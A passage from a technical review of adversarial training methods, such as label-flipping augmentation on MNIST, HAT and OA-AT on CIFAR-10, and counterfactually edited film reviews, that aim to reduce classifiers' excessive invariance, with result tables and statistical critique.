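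The gain on coloured digits is large, even though colour and label agreed in every training image. The method lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when colour was not a shortcut. The bird result is still worse than random guessing, probably because a background is spread over the image and no single number in the code captures it. On tumour tissue, the gain of 1.6 points is smaller than the 2.1-point spread between training runs.

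The choice of direction is crucial, since equal noise on every number in the code did not help. Noise without the penalty on differing outputs did not help either, probably because the cross-entropy becomes less sensitive to noise as the classifier grows more confident.

The method assumes that the number in the code most strongly correlated with the label is the shortcut. This is false in Tramèr and colleagues' model, where x1 has a correlation of 1 with the true label and x2 has a correlation of 0.98. If the code consisted of the model's features, the method would add slightly more noise to x1 than to x2, and the noise would distort x1 more because x1 is only half as large. The method works on coloured digits because one number encodes colour, while shape is spread over many numbers that each correlate weakly with the label. If one number captured the feature that people use, the method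 would train the classifier to ignore it.

None of the experiments directly tests for excessive invariance. They all break the link between shortcut and label, and none has people label edited images. The classifier must use shape to some extent to score 70% on reversed colours, which is indirect evidence against excessive invariance. A direct test would redraw each "3" as an "8" in the same colour, which moves it from the low class to the high one, and count how often the prediction stays the same.

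## Training on digits whose label has been changed

Unlike rotating and shifting, label-flipping augmentation adds digits whose true label has changed and gives them their new label. Rauter and colleagues tried it on MNIST in 2023, using the label-changing digits that Tramèr and colleagues had designed as an attack. With human labels, it restored some of the agreement with people that adversarial training had removed. But it also greatly reduced resistance to sensitivity attacks unless the network trained on these digits and ordinary perturbed digits at the same time.

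### Five ways of retraining one small network

The network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The researchers trained it on ordinary digits and then made an adversarially trained version. In each iteration they took 1,000 training images, ran projected gradient descent (PGD) against the current network with an l∞ limit of 0.3, and trained on the resulting images with their original labels.

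The label-changing digits for training came from the 2020 program. Its edits don't depend on the network, so the researchers could use one set of 500 digits throughout training, whereas PGD has to start again whenever the network changes. Ten people labelled the 500 digits, and each digit's label was the most common answer. The researchers also used 500 digits labelled by the algorithm.

They retrained both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network on each kind of label, in four sequential runs. In a fifth run, called simultaneous training, they trained the ordinary network further, using both freshly perturbed digits and the 500 human-labelled ones in every iteration.

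The table gives clean accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images and two kinds of robustness. Sensitivity robustness is accuracy on 100 test digits perturbed by PGD at 0.3. Invariance robustness is the share of 100 hand-edited digits from the 2020 study for which the network's label matches the one people gave.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Sensitivity robustness | Invariance robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
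| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then label-changing digits with algorithm-set labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing digits with algorithm-set labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then label-changing digits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
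| Ordinary, then both kinds of digit simultaneously | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

No retrained network reached the ordinary network's 80.0% on the hand-edited digits. Adversarial training had lowered invariance robustness by 22.1 points, and simultaneous training recovered 13.1 of them, or about 60%. But simultaneous training also lowered sensitivity robustness by 9.9 points, while clean accuracy barely changed.

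Training in sequence gave a much worse tradeoff. Retraining the adversarially trained network on human-labelled digits raised its invariance robustness by 9.1 points but lowered its sensitivity robustness by 36.8 points. This is probably because the second phase used only the 500 edited digits, so nothing in the loss preserved what the network had learned about small perturbations. The ordinary network, which had not been adversarially trained, had no such robustness to lose, but retraining still lowered its clean accuracy by 4.9 points and did not improve its invariance robustness.

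### What wrong labels teach

Rauter and colleagues define the algorithm-set label as the label of the starting input. If the program turns a "3" into something that people read as a "5", the training label is still "3". Training on that image and label rewards the network for an invariance error. If the edit fails and people still read a "3", the label is correct.

The program's success rates in the 2020 study ranged from 21% for l∞ edits at a limit of 0.3 to 55% for l0 edits. Rauter and colleagues do not say which kind they generated, so about 100 to 275 of the 500 labels may have been wrong, with some further digits that people could not agree on.

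In their abstract, they blame the program for failing to determine the labels correctly, but it was never meant to do that, since Tramèr and colleagues took their labels from people. The program does edit each image toward a target digit, which could be used as the label. For l0 edits, that label would be right about as often as people read a new digit. For l∞ edits, it would be wrong more often than right. For both kinds of edit, it is hard to avoid having people check the labels.

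Clean accuracy fell to 7.9%, which is worse than guessing. A network that always answered "5", the rarest digit in the test set, would score 8.9%. The retrained network must therefore have learned something systematically false. This would be expected if it had learned that shapes like a "5" belong to class "3", because it would then misclassify real 5s too.

Wrong labels also have more influence on training than their number suggests. For a network with softmax outputs, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of the labelled class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. A correctly labelled digit might have p = 0.99, so its gradient has size 0.01. If the network gives an edited digit a probability of 0.99 of being a "5" but the label is "3", p might be 0.001, and the gradient has size 0.999, about 100 times as large. In the sequential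 runs, the training data included no ordinary digits to counteract this effect.

The adversarially trained network kept 92.0% clean accuracy after training on the same kind of labels. That fits this account, because the network already gave the old label to many edited digits, so their losses were small and changed little. But its invariance robustness fell from 57.9% to 28.0%, and it also lost most of its sensitivity robustness.

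Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) saw a similar collapse on a different task in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Their method adds edited images to the training data after a "teacher" has judged whether the edit changed the true label. When they replaced the teacher's judgments with coin tosses as a control, accuracy dropped to chance on a synthetic data set where the class depends on the brightness of a square.

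Training on mislabelled images does not always harm a classifier, however. Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025), in *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, altered images slightly until a classifier assigned them to another class, then trained new classifiers on the altered images with that wrong class as the label. The new classifiers were accurate on unaltered images and relied less on spurious correlations. The wrong labels probably did no harm because the edits add features that the first classifier associates with the new class, and those features also go with that class in real data. When a "3" is edited to look like a "5" but keeps the label "3", its most visible features instead belong to a different class from its label.

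### Two objectives that want different answers

Simultaneous training can also give the network conflicting labels for the same input, even when the human labels are correct. Suppose an edit within the l∞ limit of 0.3 turns a "3" into a "5", and the network has learned from the human label to output "5". When adversarial training reaches the original "3", PGD searches within 0.3 of it for an input that the network does not classify as a "3". The edited digit is such an input, and training on it pushes the network's output back toward "3". If both examples have equal weight, the network minimizes its loss by giving each class a probability of 1/2, which leaves a loss of 1 bit on each example.

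This conflict arises only if the edit lies within the limit. The l0 edits change pixels by more than 0.5, so they lie outside an l∞ limit of 0.3, at least when measured from the original image. For l∞ edits at 0.3, the two requirements contradict each other. Lowering the limit for the adversarial half would ease the conflict, but Rauter and colleagues kept it at 0.3 and left other limits to future work.

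A perturbed digit can conflict with its training label even if its most likely class hasn't changed. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats the true label as a probability for each class, so a sloppy digit might be 90% "3" and 10% "5". A perturbation can shift these probabilities to 60% and 40% while the training label stays the same. The paper shows that any mismatch between the true and assigned distributions amounts to label noise. By this standard, the human-labelled digits correct a few hundred labels, while PGD adds new noise to the other two thirds of the training inputs in every iteration.

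### When simultaneous training comes out ahead

To compare networks on a single scale, Rauter and colleagues imagine that an adversary attacks every input and that a share p of the attacks change the true label. The combined robustness of a network is then p times its invariance robustness plus (1 − p) times its sensitivity robustness. As fractions, the scores are:

- ordinary training: 0.800p
- adversarial training: 0.579p + 0.889(1 − p) = 0.889 − 0.310p
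- simultaneous training: 0.710p + 0.790(1 − p) = 0.790 − 0.080p

Simultaneous training beats adversarial training when 0.790 − 0.080p > 0.889 − 0.310p, which means p > 0.430. It beats ordinary training when 0.790 − 0.080p > 0.800p, that is, when p < 0.898. No sequentially trained network is best at any value of p.

| Share of label-changing attacks | Ordinary | Adversarial | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
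| 0% | 0.0% | 88.9% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 82.7% | 77.4% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 73.4% | 75.0% |
| 80% | 64.0% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 57.9% | 71.0% |

The lead is small over much of the range from 0.430 to 0.898. It is 1.6 points with an even mix of attacks and peaks at about 8.5 points when four in five attacks change the label, a mix that few defenders would expect.

A fixed p also assumes that the adversary doesn't adapt to the network. An adversary who knows the network's weakness would use only the attack that works better against it, so each network would score the lower of its two figures, which is 0.0% for ordinary training, 57.9% for adversarial training and 71.0% for simultaneous training. This seems a stronger argument for simultaneous training than the range of p, since it doesn't require guessing p.

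### How much 100 test digits can show

The standard error of an accuracy q measured on n test digits is √(q(1 − q)/n). With 100 digits, it is 4.0 points for the ordinary network (80%), 4.5 points for simultaneous training (71%) and 4.9 points for adversarial training (57.9%). If the scores are treated as independent, the 13.1-point gain of simultaneous over adversarial training is about two standard errors of the difference, and the 9-point gap to the ordinary network is about one and a half. The networks were tested on the same digits, so the comparison may be somewhat more precise than this, but the paper gives no digit-by-digit results.

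The limits of the winning range are therefore imprecise. Its lower end is the 9.9-point loss in sensitivity robustness divided by the sum of that loss and the 13.1-point gain. Changing either number by one standard error can put the lower end anywhere between about 0.27 and 0.61, so giving it to three decimals overstates its precision.

Some of the figures are also odd. A share of 100 digits must be a whole percentage, but 57.9%, 77.9%, 25.9% and 88.9% are not. They may be averages over several measurements, but the paper does not explain this. The clean accuracy of 99.9%, from a two-layer network, would mean half as many errors as the best published result of a few years earlier. The adversarially trained network has 96.2% clean accuracy and 88.9% sensitivity robustness, both lower than the 99% and 92% of the network with the same architecture in the 2020 study. A poorly tuned baseline may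 account for part of the apparent gains or losses from simultaneous training.

A more serious question is whether Rauter and colleagues tested networks on hand-edited digits whose label had not changed. Tramèr and colleagues edited 50 test images by hand, so the 100 digits are probably two versions of each, one at a limit of 0.3 and one at 0.4. At success rates of 26% and 88%, 13 of the edits at 0.3 and 44 of those at 0.4 would have changed the label. The other 43 digits either kept their label or divided the labelers. If Rauter and colleagues counted all 100, a network that always gave the original label could score up to 43%.

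The 2020 results suggest this may matter. The provably robust network agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made edits at 0.4. A network that never changed its answer would get the same score, because people kept the original label on 12% of those edits.

If every network got the 43 unchanged digits right, the ordinary network would have matched people on 37 of the 57 changed digits (65%), the adversarially trained one on about 15 (26%), and the simultaneously trained one on 28 (49%). This rough reconstruction suggests that the simultaneously trained network still misclassified about half of the changed digits, which is not apparent from its overall figure of 71.0%.

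### Stopping at a good moment

Simultaneous training was unstable, with scores rising and falling between iterations. The network reached 87% sensitivity robustness and 76% invariance robustness after 923 iterations, but finished at 79.0% and 71.0%. With the scores from iteration 923, simultaneous training would lead for p between 0.095 and 0.956, nearly the whole range.

Rauter and colleagues mention this as an example of what early stopping might achieve. They describe no separate set for choosing the iteration, and if they chose it by its score on the 100 test digits, that score overestimates performance. Accuracy fluctuates across the hundreds of networks, so the best score partly reflects luck on these particular digits. It would be better to choose the iteration on half of the hand-edited digits and report the score on the other half, but with only 50 digits left for the final test,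 the standard error would grow to more than six points.

The instability may be related to the conflict between the two objectives, though Rauter and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Another possible cause is that the network memorized the edited digits. By iteration 923, it had trained on the same 500 edited digits 923 times, while the 1,000 perturbed digits per iteration add up to about 15 passes through the MNIST training set, each with fresh perturbations. A network can fit 500 fixed images without learning which strokes matter. More edited digits would help, but the program takes minutes to make each one, and having ten people label one edited version of every MNIST training image would take 600,000 judgments.

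### Larger and automatic versions

Searches found no repeat of this experiment with more digits or on another image data set, though Rauter and colleagues asked for both. An earlier preprint by Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, reports preliminary gains against both kinds of error from training on distances between examples.

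Bender and colleagues' counterfactual knowledge distillation comes closest to automating this approach. A generative model edits a training image until the classifier's answer changes to a chosen class. A teacher then compares the two images to judge whether the true label changed. The teacher can be a person, a second network trained on data without the misleading correlation, or a program that checks whether the edit fell on the relevant part of the image. According to the paper, the edited image enters the training set with the new label if the true label changed, and with the old label otherwise.

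The researchers tested it on five data sets in which a shortcut correlates with the class. In the follicle images, for example, the class depends on the layers of cells around an egg cell, but the follicle's size also predicts the class well. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut. Most of the results use the second network as teacher.

| Task | Shortcut | Original classifier | After retraining | Best competing method |
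|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Tumour tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Follicle type | Follicle size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

These gains are large, even though the competing methods were given information about which images contained the shortcut. But the results depended heavily on the image generator. With two of the three alternative generators, the result on the square task stayed at 51.1%.

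It is less certain that label-changing edits produced the gains. The pseudocode in the same paper adds only the edits that left the true label unchanged, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), which automates the method further, also discards edits that changed the label. In that form, the method is label-preserving augmentation. The generator searches for edits that change the classifier's answer, so it can find sensitivity errors but not invariance errors, where the answer stays the same. The retrained classifiers must use the relevant feature more, because they score so well on images without the shortcut, but nobody has tested them on edits that change only that feature.

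Bender and colleagues offer a way to choose a stopping point. Their validation images contain the same shortcuts as the training images, so accuracy on them is misleading. They instead edit the validation images and select the network for which the teacher most often confirms that the true label changed along with the prediction.

Other recent work alters labels or generates class-changing images for different purposes:

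- *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) cuts the main object out of a photograph to produce an example whose label has changed. A photograph of an empty lake is no longer a duck, but it may not belong to any other class either, and an invariance error requires a new class that people can name.
- Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, generate altered inputs during training and pull those that the network assigns to a new class towards real examples of that class. This improved robustness to adversarial examples. The new label is the network's target and not a human judgment, and the method can also make a network less sensitive to features chosen by the user, such as a loan applicant's age.
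- *CounterFlow* (2026) generates class-changing versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in order to explain classifiers. It could replace the slow 2020 program as a source of training examples.

People or a model would still have to confirm the new labels. For text, *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) trains a classifier to predict whether an edit has flipped the label, because assuming that edits never change the label can hurt both robustness and accuracy.

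## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 that limits excess robustness

Relabeling edited images by hand is slow even for 500 digits, and adversarial training perturbs every training image again in every pass through the data. Several groups have therefore kept adversarial training but changed its loss or its perturbation limit, so that the network is no longer trained to keep the old label where the true label may have changed. They worked mostly on CIFAR-10 between 2019 and 2022, with networks that are small by current standards. All of their methods use a neural network's predictions, rather than human labels, as the oracle for perturbed images.

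These methods aim to prevent overly large margins. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, define an image's margin along a direction as the distance it can move that way before the predicted class changes. Adversarial training with an l∞ limit of 8/255 is meant to make every margin at least 8/255. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that it makes margins larger than necessary along certain directions that attacks use, which lowers clean accuracy. If the margin from a bird towards a deer is 20/255 but people already see a deer at 12/255, the classifier makes an invariance error on every image between those two points.

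### Helper examples past the adversarial one

To shorten such margins, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli proposed helper-based adversarial training (HAT):

1. Train an ordinary network on unmodified images and freeze it.
2. For each training image x, run PGD against the network being made robust, which gives a perturbation δ within the limit.
3. Double the perturbation to get a helper example, x + 2δ.
4. Label the helper with the class that the ordinary network predicts for x + δ.

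Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, write the loss for one image as

CE(f(x), y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) + γ · CE(f(x + 2δ), h),

where f is the network in training, p(x) its class probabilities, CE the cross-entropy and h the helper's label. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. The first two terms are those of TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training that matches the prediction for the perturbed image to the prediction for the clean one. The weight λ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. HAT adds the last term.

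Suppose PGD moves a bird 8/255 towards a deer, and the ordinary network then predicts "deer". The KL term pushes the robust network towards "bird" at 8/255, and the helper term pushes it towards "deer" at 16/255, so the boundary should settle between those distances. With TRADES alone, this image's loss doesn't stop the boundary from moving out to 20/255 or further.

The helper's label is a poor substitute for a human label, because ordinary networks change their answers under perturbations that people can't see. A person may still see a bird at 16/255, and the paper's abstract calls the helpers "wrongly labelled". HAT therefore shortens margins whether or not the true label changes nearby. It can also lengthen them, because if the ordinary network still predicts "bird" at 8/255, the last term rewards predicting "bird" at 16/255.

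HAT also relies on PGD, which searches for perturbations that change the network's prediction, whereas an invariance error leaves the prediction unchanged. The program that Tramèr and colleagues wrote for MNIST can find such edits because it searches without a classifier. Doubling a PGD perturbation produces one only if the perturbation happens to point in the same direction as the edit.

The example settings in Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code release, *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (HAT), are 50 epochs of ordinary training followed by 50 epochs of HAT, with λ = 2.5 and γ = 0.5. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the release lists 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks. At 12/255, the figures are 79.30% and 33.47%.

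In *Adversarial Training without Hard Labels*, Al-Najjar, Megyeri and Jelasity (2024) reran HAT and its competitors with the same training setup, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives their averages over three ResNet-18 runs, with robustness measured by AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Under AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Under AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
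|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.11% | 0% | 76.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 84.96% | 47.17% | 56.41% | 22.49% |
| TRADES | 84.09% | 50.26% | 57.23% | 23.83% |
| HAT | 85.45% | 49.68% | 58.39% | 23.78% |
| Al-Najjar and colleagues' loss | 86.33% | 50.56% | 62.25% | 24.20% |

Compared with TRADES, HAT gained 1.36 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.58 points under attack. On CIFAR-100 it gained 1.16 points and lost almost nothing. These results roughly support the claim that HAT improves accuracy without compromising robustness, but the gains are small. The helper examples may not account for all of them, because HAT also used a lower λ, which favours clean accuracy by itself. TRADES ran with λ = 5 on both data sets, while HAT ran with λ = 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on CIFAR-100.

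The last row shows that clean accuracy is weak evidence about invariance errors. Al-Najjar and colleagues train the network's outputs for both the clean and the perturbed image to match an ordinary network's output for the clean image. A bird image that looks like a deer after perturbation therefore still gets the bird's target. Although their loss ignores such label changes, it beat HAT on both data sets.

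### Two kinds of perturbation

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) sought robustness on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 16/255, where some perturbations still look harmless and others begin to change what people see. They first showed that existing methods work badly when trained at this larger limit. Raising the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93% with adversarial training and from 80.53% to 75.30% with TRADES. With TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 also fell, from 49.42% to 35.12%. They illustrate the cause with a perturbed frog that looks partly like a deer but keeps the training label "frog".

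Ideally, they write, a network should keep its prediction when the oracle's label stays the same, switch to the oracle's new label when it changes, and be free to predict anything when no label fits. Since labelling images by hand during training would be too expensive, they use one kind of attack to produce label-preserving perturbations and another to produce label-changing ones. They call the method oracle-aligned adversarial training (OA-AT).

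The perturbation limit is 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then rises steadily to 16/255. Up to 12/255, the loss resembles that of TRADES, because Addepalli and colleagues assume that people can't see perturbations of this size. In the last quarter of training, two kinds of step alternate:

- **Label-preserving step.** PGD raises the cross-entropy while keeping down a perceptual distance between the clean and the perturbed image. The loss then pulls the prediction for the perturbed image towards p(x), the prediction for the clean one.
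- **Label-changing step.** PGD raises only the cross-entropy, within a larger limit of at least 16/255, which gives a perturbation δ̂. The program cuts δ̂ back to the current limit, which gives δ̃, and uses the loss KL(p(x + δ̃) ‖ α p(x) + (1 − α) p(x + δ̂)).

Both steps also include the cross-entropy on the clean image. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8 during the last quarter, and the weight of the perceptual distance rises from 0 to 1. OA-AT also uses adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which, before each update, slightly shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises the loss. This tends to help robustness carry over to test images.

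Suppose the network gives the clean image 90% "frog" and 5% "deer", and gives the strongly perturbed image 10% "frog" and 85% "deer". With α = 0.8, the target for the moderately perturbed image is 0.8 · 90% + 0.2 · 10% = 74% "frog" and 0.8 · 5% + 0.2 · 85% = 21% "deer". The network may become less confident, but "frog" is still the most likely class in the target.

This is true of any image that the network recognizes clearly. If the network favours "frog" over "deer" by a gap g on the clean image, the target favours "frog" by at least 0.8g − 0.2, which is positive when g is more than 0.25. OA-AT can therefore soften the old label, but it teaches a new one only for images that the network was already unsure about. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, discussed in the previous section, would count even the softening as a correction. So would *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*,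 which argues that fully confident labels are inappropriate for some perturbed images near a class boundary.

### A network as its own oracle

The label-changing step uses the network's prediction as a proxy for the label a person would give. If the network still outputs "frog" for a strongly perturbed image that people see as a deer, both parts of the target put the most weight on "frog", and the loss reinforces the invariance error.

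Addepalli and colleagues justify the proxy by observing that perturbations computed against robust networks tend to look like another class. They support this with a toy model in which one feature strongly predicts the oracle's label and many others predict it weakly. Attacks on an ordinary classifier change the weak features, which leaves the true label unchanged, while attacks on a robust classifier change the strong feature. But this assumes that the robust classifier relies on the feature that people use. In the toy model of Tramèr and colleagues, robust training favours x2, the counterpart of the number of bright pixels in an "8", so an attack on the robust classifier changes x2 without changing the true label.

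The perceptual distance has a similar weakness. OA-AT uses LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which compares two images by their activations inside a network, here a running average of the one being trained. If that network is insensitive to a feature, editing the feature barely changes the activations, so the LPIPS distance may be small even if the edit changes the true label. The paper includes a theorem that, with a suitable weight on LPIPS, the attack finds only label-preserving images. The proof assumes that a label-changing edit strongly changes a robust network's activations, which may not hold if the network is excessively invariant.

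### Accuracy at 8/255 and 16/255

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results of Addepalli and colleagues. They tuned the baselines for the smaller network, ResNet-18, to about 80% clean accuracy. They regard the perturbations from Square and Ray-S, search attacks that use no gradients, as label-preserving.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Search attacks, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
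|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 79.38% | 48.68% | 25.43% | 17.00% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 80.53% | 49.42% | 26.20% | 18.23% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES with AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% | 19.23% |
| ResNet-18, OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% | 22.05% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% | 23.11% |
| WideResNet-34-10, OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% | 26.57% |

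OA-AT had nearly the same clean accuracy as the strongest baseline, but its robust accuracy was one to two points higher at 8/255 and two to four points higher against the search attacks at 16/255. On CIFAR-100, the larger network's clean accuracy also rose from 62.73% to 65.73%.

Baselines vary considerably between papers, however. The TRADES ResNet-18 of Al-Najjar and colleagues reached 84.09% clean accuracy and 50.26% under AutoAttack, which is 3.85 points higher in clean accuracy and 0.62 points lower in robustness than OA-AT's ResNet-18. The training setups differ, and Addepalli and colleagues deliberately chose settings that give about 80% clean accuracy, but the gap in clean accuracy is larger than most of the gains that either paper reports.

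Removing parts of OA-AT shows which ones its results depend on. GAMA, used in two of the columns, is a gradient-based attack, so its perturbations at 16/255 may change the true label. Square is the stronger of the two search attacks.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |
| Without the mixed target (α = 1) | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
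| Without LPIPS | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
| Without either | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| Without either, limit fixed at 16/255 | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |

Raising the limit gradually adds 5.52 points of clean accuracy, and the two oracle-related parts together add 3.08. Most of the gain over naive training at 16/255 therefore comes from the gradual increase rather than from distinguishing label-preserving from label-changing images.

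The two oracle-related parts lower accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 by 2.20 points but under Square by only 0.85. We would expect this if they made the network more likely to change its prediction when the true label changes, but also if they simply made it easier to fool with gradient-based attacks. Human labels for the GAMA images would show which explanation is right.

The image-contrast results have the same limitation. Addepalli and colleagues noticed that a perturbation of 16/255 often changes what a low-contrast image shows, while high-contrast images keep their appearance. OA-AT's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast test images, and they take this as evidence that OA-AT adds robustness to label-preserving attacks and not to label-changing ones. But they judged the changes in appearance by looking at examples, and a smaller advantage on low-contrast images doesn't show that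 the network assigned the new label to the images that changed.

Searches found no published score for either method on human-labelled photographs whose correct label had changed. Addepalli and colleagues list agreement with the oracle on such images among their goals, then set it aside because labelling is difficult. Any reduction in invariance errors is therefore inferred from margins and clean accuracy for HAT, and from accuracy and contrast for OA-AT. A model could even score higher at 16/255 by making invariance errors, because the original label is counted as correct for every perturbed image.

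The same problem may arise at lower perturbation limits, where OA-AT always enforces the original label. Raters judged that over a quarter of the adversarial images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network at 8/255 no longer fit their original label, though the share may be lower for a much less robust ResNet-18.

### A separate limit for each image

Because a single perturbation limit may be too large for some images, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, give each training image its own limit and adjust it during training. In each epoch, PGD attacks the image at its previous limit plus a small step. If the network still gives the right class, the limit goes up. If not, PGD tries the previous limit, and the limit goes down if that attack succeeds too. Images that the network already misclassifies enter training unperturbed. On CIFAR-10,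 a ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 83.20% to 87.26%, while its accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 62.71% clean accuracy, against 50.99% for a network trained at a fixed limit of 16/255. Under attacks towards a randomly chosen class, it was better than the fixed-limit network at 8/255 (54.63% against 49.11%) but much worse at 16/255 (22.72% against 35.82%).

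Balaji and colleagues report that images with small limits often looked ambiguous to them, while images with large limits had an obvious class. This suggests that the limits partly follow human judgment, but the rule depends only on the network's predictions. If the network is insensitive to an edit that turns a bird into a deer, PGD fails to change its prediction and the limit for that bird goes up. In the next epoch, training pushes the network to predict "bird" over an even larger region. The method should reduce excessive invariance where the network is already sensitive to the right features, but could increase it elsewhere.

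Liang and colleagues also vary the limit but set it in groups. They use a separate network to measure the margin of each image it classifies correctly, and the 40% with the smallest margins share the lowest limit. Images that this network misclassifies get a limit of zero. The final network also learns to match the outputs of a teacher on clean images. The teacher is a second, mildly robust network, trained at 6/255 for example. They report higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with competitive robustness.

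### Later work on the tradeoff

In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) add helper examples to methods that prevent robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy when adversarial training runs too long. Those methods usually reduce clean accuracy, and the helper examples recovered some of it without lowering robust accuracy. They require almost no extra computation because they can be obtained while generating the adversarial examples.

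Recent papers on the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy still cite Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's paper, including *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), which introduces dummy classes, and *Robust Alignment* (2026). Robust accuracy has since risen well beyond that of HAT and OA-AT. With extra training images, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli reached 62.83% under AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with 91.47% clean accuracy. In 2024, the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues scored about 11 points higher under attack. Searches for successors from 2025 and 2026 found no test of either HAT or OA-AT on images that people had relabelled.

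## Text edits that flip the label as training data

The CIFAR-10 methods did without human labels, which are easier to get for text. A person can change a text's true label by rewriting a few words, and usually knows the new label because they were asked to produce it. In counterfactually augmented data, each original text is paired with a minimally edited version that has a different label, and the classifier trains on both. Accuracy on edited test texts is a fairly direct measure of invariance errors. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used BERT and RoBERTa, language models small by current standards.

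### Rewriting a review to reverse its verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to edit film reviews from the IMDb data set. The workers had to reverse each review's sentiment, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One review called the film "Election" a "highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating thriller-drama". A worker changed the description to "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing" and put "thriller-drama" in sarcastic quotation marks. Other workers changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, or changed a description of a setting as fantastic to say it was only supposed to be fantastic.

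Two workers edited each of 2,500 reviews, and the researchers rejected about 2% of the results. They kept one edit per review, leaving 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. The two workers often edited different parts of the same review, and on average only about a quarter of the positions that either worker changed were changed by both.

The edits help because they leave irrelevant words unchanged. Suppose "horror" appears in 30 unfavourable reviews and 10 favourable ones. A classifier trained on these reviews can use the word to predict an unfavourable verdict. If workers then edit all 40 reviews to reverse the verdict but keep "horror", the original and edited reviews together contain the word in 40 reviews of each kind, so it no longer predicts the verdict. Kaushik and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained only on original reviews gave high weights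 to words like "horror" and "romantic", and that these words were no longer predictive in the combined data.

The table shows two classifiers' accuracy on the original test reviews and on their edited versions. The Bi-LSTM is a small recurrent network trained from scratch, while BERT was pretrained on a large amount of other text.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
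|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and their edits | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 19,000 original | 86.3% | 68.0% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 edits | 88.7% | 79.5% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

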